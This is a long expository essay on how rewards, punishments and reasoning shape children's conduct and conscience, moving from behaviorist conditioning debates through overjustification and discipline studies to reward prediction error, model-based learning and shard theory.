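Some behaviorists believed that they had already conditioned people in much the same way as animals. *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior* describes simple procedures for doing so and suggests that conditioning principles apply directly to some kinds of human behavior. In other experiments, people talked freely while the experimenter said "good" after every plural noun. The speakers gradually used more plurals, and Chomsky accepted that they usually did not know why.

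William Brewer (1972) introduced a draft on these experiments in *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter to the whole psychology department at the University of Illinois. He published the draft in 1974 as *There Is No Convincing Evidence for Operant or Classical Conditioning in Adult Humans*. Much later he called the letter an extraordinarily naive thing for a young assistant professor to give his senior colleagues.

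Brewer accepted that people's responses change in conditioning experiments, but argued that they change because people work out what follows what, and then expect it or decide to act on it. He relied on experiments in which this explanation and automatic conditioning lead to different predictions. If an experimenter tells people that a shock will follow a light, their palms may sweat at the light before they have received a shock. If the experimenter later says that the shocks are over, the sweating usually drops sharply, whereas conditioning theorists would expect it to fade over many trials. When researchers use another task to disguise the connection between signal and shock, people who don't notice the connection generally do not show the response.

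Brewer also explained the plural nouns. Don Dulany, a psychologist at Illinois, had found that a person might say "diamonds", hear "good" and decide that the experimenter wanted jewels. The person would then say "rubies" and "emeralds" and hear "good" again. Such people would not say they were trying to use plurals, so a careless interviewer would record them as unaware. But they were acting on a conscious idea that happened to produce plurals.

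If Brewer's conclusion also holds for children, it is a serious problem for the theory of conscience as conditioned fear. A fear that depends on what the child expects should disappear when the child is sure that nobody will find out, which is when the fear is most needed to explain good behavior. The theory would then explain children's caution about being caught better than it explains their conscience.

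Brewer's claim was too strong even for adults. Many people fear spiders they know to be harmless. Hugdahl and Öhman found in 1977 that telling people the shocks were over removed their conditioned reactions to neutral pictures but not to pictures of snakes and spiders. Weiskrantz and Warrington reported in 1979 that two patients with severe amnesia learned to blink at a signal that preceded a puff of air, although they could not remember the training. So some conditioning can occur without a matching conscious expectation, and this may depend on the stimulus, much as Garcia found in rats. A toddler who cannot yet describe the connection between an act and a scolding may also learn differently from the adults Brewer wrote about.

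### Refuted, absorbed or out of fashion

Psychologists and historians still disagree about why behaviorism declined. *What Happened to Behaviorism* (Roediger, 2004), written for the centenary of Skinner's birth, lists several possible explanations. Roediger is a cognitive psychologist with some sympathy for the behaviorists.

Perhaps nobody really refuted behaviorism. In the 1950s and 1960s, researchers found rigorous new ways to study memory and attention, and graduate students left the animal laboratories for more exciting work. Behaviorists may also have driven people away by running increasingly complicated experiments on ever smaller questions. Roediger considers Chomsky's review only a minor cause. He thinks most psychologists cared more about the new experiments, and that MacCorquodale had refuted the review "rather effectively".

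Roediger also considers the view that behaviorism is still thriving. The Association for Behavior Analysis had over 4,200 members in 2003, and about 12,000 people belonged to it or its affiliates around the world. Therapists treat phobias by extinction and commonly use behavioral methods to treat autism. His most radical suggestion is that behaviorism won, because even psychologists who study the mind now do it by recording what people do, such as pressing a button or recalling a list of words.

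The parts of behaviorism seem to have fared differently. Breland and Breland and Garcia and Koelling gave strong evidence against the idea that any animal can learn any connection equally well. Other psychologists absorbed Watson's demand for observable evidence so thoroughly that they stopped thinking of it as behaviorist. Skinner's claim that reinforcement explains all conduct is harder to classify. It was often too vague for an experiment to refute, and psychologists who wanted to study reasoning had little use for it. Fashion partly explains why they left it, but researchers also have good reason to leave a theory that does not help them with their questions.

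Psychologists who left behaviorism lost some of its focus on learning history. John Wixted, whom Roediger quotes, complains that cognitive psychologists often describe what the mind does without asking how past consequences shaped it. Kohlberg's interviews have the same gap, since he recorded for 20 years how boys reasoned about the Heinz dilemma but not what their parents and teachers had rewarded.

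## What rewards, punishments and reasons do to children's conduct

MacCorquodale had defended Skinner's account of human conduct as a hypothesis nobody had properly tested. From the late 1960s, psychologists tested parts of it on children. They promised prizes to nursery school children, rewarded toddlers for helping, and compared parents who punish with parents who explain. Some results suggested that rewards can do harm, which few behaviorists had expected.

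### Prizes for drawing

In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett set out felt-tip pens in a nursery school on the Stanford campus and watched to see which children, aged three to five, liked drawing with them. They took 51 of the children who did aside individually and assigned them to three groups. Children in the first group agreed to draw for a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Those in the second drew and then received the same certificate as a surprise. Those in the third drew and received nothing.

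One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom and nobody mentioned prizes. The children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about 9 percent of their free time drawing, compared with about 18 percent for those who had received a certificate as a surprise and about 17 percent for those who had received nothing.

The surprise group shows that the promise of a certificate, rather than the certificate itself, put children off drawing. Lepper and his colleagues explained the result by what children conclude about themselves. A girl who draws with no prize in view can only suppose that she does it because she likes drawing. If she draws to win a certificate, she has a second explanation, and she may give the first one less weight. When the prizes stop, she has less reason to draw. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect.

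Bush and Mosteller's rule cannot produce this result at any ordinary speed of learning. Under the rule, the rewarded children should have started the free period more likely to draw than the others. Their habit would then have faded, but nothing in the rule would make it weaker than the habit of children who had never received a prize.

Drawing has little to do with morality, but many parents also reward sharing or telling the truth. If the effect extends to these behaviors, a child may learn that people are kind to get a reward.

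### The dispute over the size of the effect

By the 1990s, critics of behaviorism were warning schools and businesses against rewards in general. Eisenberger and Cameron (1996), in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, replied that rewards do harm only under narrow conditions that are easy to avoid. They relied on a 1994 meta-analysis by Cameron and W. David Pierce, which statistically pooled the results of 96 experiments that compared a rewarded group with an unrewarded one.

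Eisenberger and Cameron argued that a reward's effect depends on what a person has to do to get it. An experimenter can reward people for taking part, for finishing, or for doing well. Only rewards for taking part, when they were tangible and promised beforehand, reliably reduced the time people later spent on the task. No kind of reward reliably made people say they liked the task less, and rewards for doing well made them say they liked it more.

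Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan published a larger meta-analysis of 128 experiments in 1999 and reached a much more negative conclusion about rewards. They objected that Cameron and Pierce had left out studies with extreme results and had mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, although nobody expects a reward to reduce interest in a dull task. The table gives both sides' estimates, in standard deviations, of how rewards affected the free time people spent on a task afterward. An estimate of −0.29 means that about 61 percent of unrewarded people spent more time on the task than the average rewarded person did.

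| Reward given for | Eisenberger and Cameron | Deci, Koestner and Ryan |
|---|---|---|
| taking part | −0.29 | −0.40 |
| finishing the task | −0.12 (may be chance) | −0.36 |
| doing it well | −0.13 (may be chance) | −0.28 |
| praise | +0.38 | +0.33 |

The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both found that praise increases interest and that tangible rewards promised for taking part do harm. They disagree about rewards for finishing a task or doing it well, where the behaviorists' case is weaker than they made it sound. They had only eight studies of each kind, and the range of plausible values ran down to −0.32 for finishing and −0.34 for doing well, so their data could not exclude a harm as large as the one they accepted for taking part.

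Cameron and Pierce replied, with Katherine Banko, in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation: The myth continues* (2001). They now separated interesting tasks from dull ones. On interesting tasks, they found that tangible rewards did harm when the experimenter had promised them and tied them only loosely to how well people did. On dull tasks, rewards increased the time people chose to spend. It therefore seems safe to assume that a tangible reward does harm when it is promised in advance for something the child already enjoys and need not do well. Whether rewards that depend on finishing or on quality also do harm remains in dispute. Deci and his colleagues also found that tangible rewards tended to harm children more than college students, and that praise helped children less.

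Eisenberger and Cameron also offered explanations that do not depend on what children conclude about themselves. One is satiation: a child who has drawn more than usual to earn a prize may have had enough of drawing for a while. Another is negative contrast, in which an animal or person who loses an expected reward reacts by temporarily doing less than before the rewards began. Neither explains Lepper's result very well. The children in his study drew for only a few minutes and were tested at least a week later, when any boredom should have worn off.

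The behaviorists' best evidence comes from studies of repeated rewards. In most overjustification experiments, researchers rewarded people once and tested them once. Several studies with many rewarded sessions followed by many unrewarded ones mostly showed no lasting harm. In one exception, Greene, Sternberg and Lepper found in 1976 that children who had earned rewards for their least preferred mathematics activities did less of them afterward, while children rewarded for their favorites did not. This seems to contradict the overjustification account, because if rewards displace enjoyment, children should have lost interest in their favorites.

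Rewards may even encourage honesty. Eisenberger proposed that when hard work regularly brings rewards, the feeling of effort becomes a secondary reinforcer and people mind effort less, even on other tasks. Eisenberger and Cameron cite an experiment in which college students rewarded for high effort were later better at resisting the temptation to cheat. This fits the older finding that honest children tend to be good at waiting and concentrating.

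### Paying toddlers to help

Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds*, studied helping rather than drawing. An experimenter at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and strained to reach it, and a toddler could pick it up and hand it back. For a third of the children, the experimenter held out a toy cube, which worked a machine that made an attractive jingling sound, and said, "For this, you get a cube." She thanked and praised another third, and took the object from the rest without a word.

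Once a child had helped five times, the experimenter stopped all rewards and praise and dropped things nine more times. A musical toy was now in the opposite corner, so helping meant leaving a game. Children who had earlier received no response helped 89 percent of the time, and those who had been praised helped 81 percent of the time, which is not a significant difference. Those who had received cubes helped 53 percent of the time.

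There were only 12 children in each group, but the gap is large. Satiation cannot explain it, since all the children had helped five times before the test. The result also counts against Eisenberger and Cameron's finding of no reliable harm from rewards for completing a task, because the child earned each cube by handing over the object. Negative contrast could still explain the gap, since the cubes had stopped only minutes before and a child who has just stopped receiving them may be annoyed for a while. Warneken and Tomasello could have tested this by bringing the children back a week later, as Lepper did.

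Even apart from the effect of the cubes, the toddlers' behavior is hard for behaviorists to explain. Children of 20 months have had little time to earn rewards for picking up strangers' pens, yet those who got no response kept helping almost every time. Warneken and Tomasello took this as evidence that helping begins as something children want to do. A follower of Skinner could say that parents thank toddlers dozens of times a day, and that being thanked irregularly makes a habit last. That would explain why the unrewarded toddlers kept helping, but it also implies that five cubes should have strengthened the habit further.

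The comparison left out 13 children, five because they moved freely about the room but never helped, and eight because they would not leave their parents. Warneken and Tomasello accepted that rewards might be useful where a child has little inclination to help, and there is some support for this from younger children. In 2017 Audun Dahl and colleagues gave infants of 13 to 18 months encouragement and praise for helping. Those under 15 months helped about twice as often as infants who got neither, and went on helping more for several trials after the encouragement stopped. Encouragement and praise made no difference to the older infants. Praise may therefore help start the habit that the 20-month-olds already had. This roughly fits a behaviorist account, although the infants must have had some wish to please or to join in for praise to work.

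Rewards also reduced later helping among older children, aged 6 to 12, in a 1989 study by Richard Fabes and colleagues. Sharing is harder than helping because the child gives something up. In *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016) gave 96 children chances to even out an unfair division of goods. The children had worked for the goods together in one situation and got them by luck in another, and in the third one child decided how to divide them. In all three, children who had earlier received a material reward for sharing equally were less willing to share at their own expense than children who had received praise or no reward. Ulber and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that the children were retaliating against their partner for ending the rewards.

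A more recent replication, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024), from the University of Antioquia in Colombia, is less clear. It describes four-year-olds who picked up fallen objects, some of them for a reward. None of the rewarded children stopped helping when the rewards ended, and the study presents this as agreeing with Warneken and Tomasello. But in the original experiment two of the 12 rewarded children did stop, and the main finding was that rewarded children helped less often. Whether a child stops altogether is too crude a measure to show a drop in how often children help.

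### Threats

If a large reward can weaken a child's own reasons for doing something, a severe threat might weaken the child's own reasons for not doing something. Jonathan Freedman had tested this in 1965 with boys of about seven to ten. He told them not to play with an attractive toy robot, threatening some mildly and others severely, and left them alone with it. Nearly all obeyed. Some weeks later a different adult let the boys play with the same toys and did not mention the rule. Many more of the severely threatened boys than the mildly threatened ones played with the robot.

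Freedman also ran a version in which he stayed in the room after giving the warning, and the difference between mild and severe threats largely disappeared. So the boys seem to have needed a chance to disobey and to turn it down for what they took to be their own reasons. Parke, by contrast, found that a loud buzzer worked better than a soft one for boys who heard little explanation, but he tested them in the same session, while the punishment was fresh. A strong punishment may produce more obedience at first and less a month later.

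Studies of punishment at home point the same way. In a 2021 review in *The Lancet*, Anja Heilmann and colleagues examined 69 studies that followed children over time. Physical punishment predicted more behavior problems later, and they found no sign that it led to improvement. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to be hit, so some doubt about cause remains. Children who behave badly are also punished more, but this did not seem to explain the whole pattern.

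### Hoffman's three kinds of discipline

Martin Hoffman thought researchers had compared the wrong things when they asked how much parents punished. In 1967, he and Herbert Saltzstein proposed sorting discipline by the motive it appeals to. In power assertion, the parent hits, threatens, or takes away a toy or a privilege. In love withdrawal, the parent shows anger or disappointment by turning away, refusing to speak, or saying that the child is hard to love. In induction, the parent explains how the child's act affects other people. A father whose daughter has pushed a boy off a swing might smack her, ignore her for an hour, or tell her that the boy is crying because his knee hurts and that she could help him up.

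Hoffman and Saltzstein asked seventh graders in the Detroit area, and some of their parents, how the parents handled misbehavior. They measured the children's guilt by having them finish stories about wrongdoing. They also collected classmates' ratings of who was considerate and reports of whether each child owned up after doing wrong. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers often used power assertion scored low on most of the measures, and those whose mothers used induction scored high. Love withdrawal made little consistent difference, contrary to what Sears had found. The pattern hardly appeared among lower-class children, and fathers' discipline mattered little in either group. Hoffman could not explain the class difference well.

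He did explain how induction might work. Any discipline has to get the child's attention, and a little anger or firmness does that. Too much makes the girl think about herself and what will happen to her. If she is calm enough to listen, her father's words direct her attention to the boy's knee. She already tends to feel upset when someone else is upset, and now she learns that she is the cause, which turns the feeling into guilt. Later she remembers that pushing hurts people but forgets that her father told her, so the idea seems to be her own.

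As in Mowrer's theory, an unpleasant feeling comes to accompany the thought of a certain act. But Mowrer's child is afraid for herself, while Hoffman's child is upset about the boy, whose knee hurts whether or not anyone saw her.

The evidence for Hoffman's view was correlational, and children's behavior may have influenced how their parents disciplined them, since it is easier to reason with a child who listens. In 1986 Kathleen Anderson, Hugh Lytton and David Romney paired mothers with other people's sons. Mothers of well-behaved boys and mothers of boys with serious conduct problems both gave more commands and responded more negatively when they were with the difficult boys. Some of the correlation between power assertion and children's conduct must therefore come from parents reacting to their children. In studies that relied on children's reports of their parents, kinder children may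 also have described their parents' discipline as kinder.

Experiments help show whether giving children reasons causes them to behave better. In 1983 Leon Kuczynski asked nine- and ten-year-olds to work on a dull task without looking at some attractive toys. When left alone, children who had heard how disobeying would affect the experimenter kept to the rule better than children who had only been told not to look. The rule was a minor one, set in a laboratory, but Kuczynski decided which children heard which reason, so their temperaments cannot explain the difference.

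Calm explanation may not be enough, however. In a study published in 1979, Carolyn Zahn-Waxler, Marian Radke-Yarrow and Robert King trained mothers to record what happened when their toddlers hurt someone or saw someone in distress. Toddlers made amends more often when their mothers explained the harm with strong feeling ("You hurt Amy! Biting hurts!") than when they explained it neutrally. A behaviorist could fairly say that a mother's sharp voice is a well-timed punishment, and that her words tell the child what it is for. Hoffman's theory allows for this, as it treats every real case of discipline as a mixture of explanation and pressure.

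### Willing compliance

Grazyna Kochanska dealt with some of these problems by observing mothers and children together repeatedly over several years. In her laboratory at the University of Iowa, mothers asked toddlers to put away a large pile of toys and to leave some attractive objects alone. She called it "committed compliance" when a child cooperated eagerly and "situational compliance" when the child cooperated only while the mother kept up the pressure. An observer who recorded only whether the toys were put away could not tell the two apart.

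Only committed compliance was linked to good behavior when nobody was watching. A 2001 study by Kochanska, Katherine Coy and Kathleen Murray followed children from 14 to 45 months of age and found that they had much more trouble keeping up a tedious job than leaving something alone. Compliance with the two kinds of demand also seemed to develop partly separately, so a child who was eager about one was not always eager about the other. This is consistent with Hartshorne and May's finding that children's conduct varied with the situation.

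Kochanska also found that the effect of discipline depended on a child's temperament. In 1997 she reported that fearful toddlers developed stronger consciences by the age of four or five if their mothers used gentle discipline. Neither gentle nor harsher discipline made a difference for fearless toddlers, but a secure attachment and a responsive mother predicted stronger consciences in them. Eysenck had also expected children to differ by temperament, but he inferred that children who condition slowly need more training. Kochanska's results suggest that more punishment would not help fearless children, and that when they behave well, they do so because they like the parent.

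Behaviorists can partly explain why children cooperate more with responsive mothers. A mother who responds warmly and promptly to her baby becomes a strong secondary reinforcer, so her requests carry more weight later. In a 1985 experiment, Mary Parpal and Eleanor Maccoby taught some mothers to follow their child's lead in play for a few minutes at a time, and those children were then more willing to tidy up when asked. But the mothers had rewarded more or less whatever the child felt like doing, rather than tidying, and the reinforcement theories of the 1950s gave no clear reason to expect this to make a child obedient.

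Kochanska's families were mostly white and lived in one part of Iowa. Parents also influence their children through genes as well as discipline, so a cooperative mother may have a cooperative child partly because of each. Kochanska controlled for genetic influence less fully than an experiment would.

### Hitting and eating with your fingers

Turiel thought that children treat moral and conventional rules as different in kind. Moral rules, in his sense, concern harm, fairness and rights. Conventional rules, such as those about forms of address, table manners and dress, coordinate a group. Adults punish children for breaking both kinds, for example by hitting, talking out of turn or eating with their fingers. If children learned what is wrong only from punishment, they should see the two kinds as differing only in degree, with the more heavily punished act seeming worse.

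Larry Nucci and Turiel observed preschools in 1978 and recorded what happened when children broke each kind of rule. When one child hit another or took a toy, both children and teachers reacted, and the victim usually objected first. When a child broke a convention, such as where to sit for a snack, almost only the teachers reacted. The researchers then asked children who had just seen such an event whether the act would be all right if the school had no rule against it. Most said that without a rule, breaking the convention would be fine but hitting would not.

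In a study published in 1981, Judith Smetana showed 44 children between two and a half and nearly five pictures of a child shoving, hitting or refusing to share, and of a child not joining show-and-tell or not saying grace before a snack. The children considered shoving, hitting and refusing to share more serious and more deserving of punishment. They were also more likely to say that these acts would be wrong in another school, and wrong even without a rule against them.

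The last two answers are hard for a pure reinforcement account to explain. Learning theorists could easily explain why children think hitting is worse, since adults probably punish it more severely. But no one had ever rewarded or punished these children for hitting in a school without rules, and a child cannot learn from the strength of a punishment which rules an adult could cancel. The answers were also a problem for Kohlberg's theory, which held that young children equate "wrong" with "punished" and separate morality from convention only at the highest stages.

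Two later studies add to the difficulty. Nucci and Turiel interviewed Amish-Mennonite children and adolescents, whose families enforce religious rules strictly. Most said that working on Sunday would be acceptable if the Bible did not forbid it, but they did not say this about stealing or hitting. Most also denied that a command from God would make stealing right. In 1984 Smetana and colleagues compared abused, neglected and non-maltreated preschoolers from similar families. The three groups had presumably had very different experiences of punishment, yet all three distinguished moral rules from conventions in much the same way.

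Behaviorists have a good reply, which is that children could learn to sort acts by the source of their bad consequences. When a child hits someone, the victim cries, hits back or refuses to play, whether or not the school has a rule against hitting. A scolding for sitting in the wrong place depends on the adult in charge. Adults also talk about the two acts differently, saying "that hurts her" about hitting and "that's not how we do it here" about sitting in the wrong place. Turiel's own explanation is similar, since he thought children form moral ideas by noticing what acts do to people. But the reply depends on the child treating the victim's pain as a reason against the act. If a child can hit without being hit back, the crying has to matter in itself, and behaviorists still have to explain why it does.

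Others have questioned how general the distinction is. Richard Shweder and colleagues reported in 1987 that children and adults in the Indian city of Bhubaneswar treated many rules about food, dress and widowhood as binding on everyone, as Americans treat rules about harm. In 2007 Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues asked adults about harms unlike those children meet on a playground, such as whipping a sailor for drunkenness on a ship centuries ago. Many thought that an authority's permission or the period affected whether the harm was wrong, so people do not always judge harm to be wrong regardless of rules. The finding has held up well for the simple cases that preschoolers know. A 2022 meta-analysis by Ha Na Yoo and Smetana of studies of early and middle childhood confirmed that children distinguish the two kinds of rule on the standard questions.

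## How reinforcement returned: from reward prediction error to shard theory, 1997 to 2022

While developmental psychologists were finding limits to rewards, researchers in other fields were making more use of reinforcement. In the early 1980s, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced a learning rule based on how animals learn to predict events, and engineers later used similar rules to train machines. In 1997, three neuroscientists argued that certain brain cells send the signal the rule depends on. Reinforcement had returned as a computation inside the learner, where Watson and Skinner had not looked for explanations.

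### Learning from surprise

Reward prediction error is the difference between the reward a learner gets and the reward it expected. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, define the error at time *t* as

*r*(*t*) + *γ* × *V*(*t* + 1) − *V*(*t*).

Here *r*(*t*) is the reward at time *t*, and *V*(*t*) is the learner's prediction of all the reward still to come. The constant *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The error is positive when the outcome is better than predicted and negative when it is worse. The learner then corrects its prediction by a fraction of the error. In an example from Cushman's *Action, Outcome, and Value* (2013), a learner that predicted 1.3 and received 2.0 raises its prediction to 1.5.

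Because the formula includes the next prediction, a signal that predicts a reward can itself produce an error. Suppose that a light always comes one step before a drop of juice worth 1, the light comes without warning, *γ* is 1, and the learner corrects half of each error.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
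| 4 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

Over the four trials, the prediction error moves from the juice to the light. If no juice comes on the fifth trial, the error at the time the juice was due is about −0.94.

Schultz and his colleagues found this pattern in monkeys' brains. They recorded from cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, while a monkey learned to touch a lever after a light came on to get fruit juice. Before training, most of the cells fired in a burst just after the monkey received the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the cells fired less than usual just when the juice would have come. In an article by the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Montague recalls that journals rejected the group's first study on primates seven times before it appeared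 in 1996.

The recordings alone do not show that dopamine causes learning. Cushman cites later rodent studies in which experimenters stimulated dopamine pathways just after the animal did something, and the animal then did it more often in the same situation. He also cites studies in which smiling faces and social approval produced brain responses much like those to money or juice. This gives some reason to think praise can work in the same way, although few of these studies were about children.

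The formula gives a more exact account of secondary reinforcers. If a mother's smile regularly comes before food and play, the child's prediction of reward rises when she smiles, and this rise can strengthen whatever the child has just done. But the formula does not solve Skinner's problem of why approval still reinforces behavior after the food and play stop, because each smile that leads to nothing produces a negative prediction error.

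The formula also implies that praise teaches nothing new once a child fully expects it. Psychologists had seen a similar effect in animals and called it "blocking". If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and an experimenter then adds a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already fully predicts the food. By the same reasoning, a boy who always gets a biscuit for tidying up may not come to value the "well done" that his father later adds.

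The evidence gives less support to Mowrer's theory of conscience. Puffs of air and drops of salt water did not make the dopamine cells fire as juice did, and very few cells responded to signals of something unpleasant. Schultz and his colleagues suggested that some other system might treat the absence of an expected reward as a punishment. They also pointed out that the dopamine signal is a single number and does not identify which reward the animal received, so a learner that relied on it alone might look for food when it was thirsty.

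### Habits and plans

A reward often depends on something the learner did much earlier. A rat that reaches a dead end in a maze may have taken the wrong turn many steps before. Working out which earlier decisions or computations a reward should strengthen is called credit assignment. Computer scientists found two main ways for a learner to handle the delay.

A "model-free" learner stores a value for each act in each situation. In Cushman's example, the learner moves around a grid of numbered squares and gets a reward at one of them. The first time it steps east from square 24, it reaches the reward, so that step gains value. Later it happens to step east from square 23 to square 24. It gets no reward there, but a valuable step is now available, so the step from 23 gains value too. Eventually every step along a path to the reward has value, although the learner has stored nothing about where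 the path leads.

A "model-based" learner has a world model, an internal picture of how things are and what will happen next. It works out where each sequence of steps would lead and chooses the one with the best result. This takes much more computation, but the learner can change its plan as soon as it learns something new.

Psychologists can test whether an animal's learning is model-free by making a reward worthless. They train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feed it until it wants no more, and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat presses anyway, as a model-free learner would, but under others it presses less, as a learner that connects the lever with food would. Rats, and probably people, seem to learn in both ways.

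Model-free learning offers an explanation of internalization. A girl whose parents have often praised her for sharing may share when she is alone with a friend and expects no praise, because sharing has gained value in that sort of situation. She does not have to be afraid, as in Mowrer's account, or praise herself, as in Sears's. But the habit would fade without further reward, as it does under Bush and Mosteller's rule.

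### Moral judgment as stored value

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett separately used this distinction to explain a puzzle about adults' moral judgments. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. Most people approve of flipping a switch to divert it to a side track, where it will kill one person. Few approve of pushing a man in front of it to stop it, although this would also kill one person and save five.

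Cushman argues that a planner who cared equally about every life would save the five whether that meant flipping a switch or pushing a man, but that people also attach values directly to acts. Most people who have pushed someone, or seen it happen, have also seen the victim get hurt or the pusher get into trouble, so pushing a person has a strongly negative value. Flipping a switch usually harms nobody. He predicted, but had not yet tested, that people would think it worse to push a man with their hands than with their buttocks, even with equal contact and force, because people usually push with their hands.

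*Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes how children might acquire such values. They learn from experience that hitting and pushing lead to punishment and to other children's distress, and adults warn them about what will happen if they do it. A child can use these warnings in a world model to imagine the result of an act and adjust the act's stored value without trying it. This would help explain why a short reason worked so well in Parke's experiment with forbidden toys. Learning theorists can also accept Bandura's finding that children learn by watching, since people seem to update stored values when they see what happens to others.

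Crockett added a third system, which she called Pavlovian, that makes people hold back automatically when they expect something unpleasant. She described each system as "voting" for an act. The brain adds up the values the three systems give each possible act, and the act with the highest total is the most likely choice.

Cushman and Crockett also tried to explain why people think it is worse to use a person's death as a means than to cause it as a side effect. Cushman proposed that choosing a goal is itself an act with a stored value. Stopping the trolley with a man's body requires adopting the goal of harming someone, which has usually led to bad results in the past. This resembles Aronfreed's suggestion that anxiety can attach to a thought.

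Crockett proposed that people tend to stop thinking through a plan when they reach something terrible. Suppose that saving five lives counts as +5 and one death as −1, so that either plan is worth 4 to someone who thinks it through. In the side-track case, the death and the rescue are on separate branches of the plan, so a person who ignores the branch with the death still counts the +5. When the man's body is needed to stop the trolley, the rescue comes after the death on the same branch, so a person who stops at the death never counts the rescue, and the plan seems to be worth nothing. Both explanations fit people's judgments, so those judgments alone are not enough to choose between them.

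The best evidence that people attach values to acts comes from studies of pretend violence. Cushman and his colleagues asked people to perform acts such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting an experimenter's fake leg, a plastic pipe, with a hammer. People's blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, more when they did these things than when they watched someone else do them or made similar nonviolent movements. Nobody expected any harm, so the act itself seems to have been unpleasant. In another study, people's dislike of performing such acts strongly predicted how they judged moral dilemmas, even two years later, while their dislike of seeing injuries predicted little.

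These studies show that some acts are unpleasant to perform, but not that reward and punishment made them so, because nobody measured what had happened to the participants as children. Ayars (2016) raised this objection, noting a lack of evidence that people with different histories of reinforcement make different moral judgments. She also pointed out that people learn to dislike many acts without thinking them morally wrong. Smetana found that abused preschoolers distinguish moral rules from conventions much as other children do, which supports both objections.

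Cushman accepted that his account covers only some moral rules. People condemn sibling incest even when it harms nobody, and this aversion seems partly inborn. He also drew on a proposal by the psychologist James Blair that other people's distress is unpleasant to us from the start, as a loud noise was to Albert. Children would then come to dislike hitting because it makes others cry, even if no one punished them for it. Blair's evidence was that psychopaths react less to signs of distress and have trouble learning to avoid acts with unpleasant results.

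### Praise as a message

All of these accounts treat praise and scolding as rewards and punishments of a certain size. Kohlberg had objected that the effect of praise and scolding depends on what the child thinks they show. Mark Ho and several colleagues, including Cushman, tested the related question of whether people who give rewards are trying to reinforce an act or to tell the learner something.

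Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, asked people to train a virtual animal by giving it good or bad feedback. In one experiment people judged single actions, and in another they gave feedback while the animal learned. The researchers compared two kinds of learner a teacher might have in mind. One tries to maximize reward. The other treats feedback as a comment on its last action, so a reward means the action was correct and a punishment means it was incorrect.

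Feedback can be clear as a comment on each step but fail as a reward to be maximized. Suppose a teacher gives a virtual dog 2 points for each step toward a door and takes away 1 point for each step away from it. As comments, these points are clear. But a dog that wants as many points as possible should step back and forth forever, because each round trip earns 1 point and the points stop when it reaches the door. To prevent this, the teacher would have to take away at least 2 points for each step back.

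People mostly gave feedback suited to a learner that treats it as a comment, so their rewards often left loops of actions that a reward-seeking learner could repeat to collect more reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reported a strong bias toward this kind of feedback in further experiments. Sarin and colleagues (2020), in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, found that people expected a punishment that communicates its message without imposing any loss on the offender to work as well as one that does impose a loss.

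Parents probably praise in the same way. A father who says "well done!" for each block his daughter puts in the box, and "oh, don't do that" when she tips them out, gives her a reason to tip them out and start again. A few children discover this, usually with great delight, but most understand that their father wants the blocks in the box.

The experiments tested how adults teach, and the learner was a character on a screen, so they do not show that children take praise as a message. But if adults mean praise as a message, a child who understands it can learn more than one who only responds to the reward, and does not need to hear it every time. A behaviorist has to explain how the child learned to understand the message.

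### Shard theory

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an account of how reward forms human values. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner was working, summarizes their essay in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). A shard is a set of influences on decisions, formed by similar past rewards and active in similar situations. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope discussed the theory's focus on what the training of AI systems has in common with the learning people do in their lifetimes. Because of this focus, the theory begins with babies, although it is meant to help with AI.

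Pope and Turner made three assumptions about the brain:

- Genes do not specify most of the circuits in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. These circuits start out more or less random, and the child learns what they come to do.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and learns from its mistakes. This gives the child a world model without any reward.
- Inborn circuits deeper in the brain produce reward in response to simple events, such as sugar on the tongue. Reward strengthens the thoughts and other computations that led to it, so that they become more likely in similar situations.

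The second assumption helps explain how rats can learn a maze without food, which was a problem for Skinner. In shard theory, the rat learns the layout of the maze through prediction, and reward affects only what it does with that knowledge.

Pope and Turner illustrated the theory with a baby and a pouch of juice. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* retells the story, and it goes roughly like this:

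1. The baby waves its arms about, happens to grab a pouch in front of it, and gets some juice. The sugar triggers reward.
2. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that have just been active, including the one that recognized the pouch and the one that moved the hand. The baby is now more likely to reach when it sees a pouch.
3. Meanwhile, the baby's world model improves, and it can keep track of a pouch it no longer sees. One day it turns around, finds the pouch behind it and drinks. Reward now strengthens turning toward juice that is out of sight.
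4. Later the child can imagine where juice might be and how to get there. Reward strengthens whatever makes the child favor plans that end with juice.

A behaviorist would expect the first two steps, except that reward strengthens the recognition of the pouch as well as the movement. By the fourth step, the child can do something new to get juice, such as pushing a chair to the counter. Pope and Turner call the whole collection of influences the "juice shard". Because it works through the child's world model, it steers the child toward juice rather than toward any particular movement.

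Credit assignment in a baby is probably crude. Udell (2022) suggests in *Shard Theory* that reward might strengthen everything the brain has computed in the past 30 seconds, except what was already running before then. Such a rule would also strengthen computations that had nothing to do with the reward. If a baby kicks while reaching for a lollipop, the kicking gets some of the credit. But kicking does not usually lead to lollipops, so at other times it will get no credit or lose some, while reaching keeps gaining.

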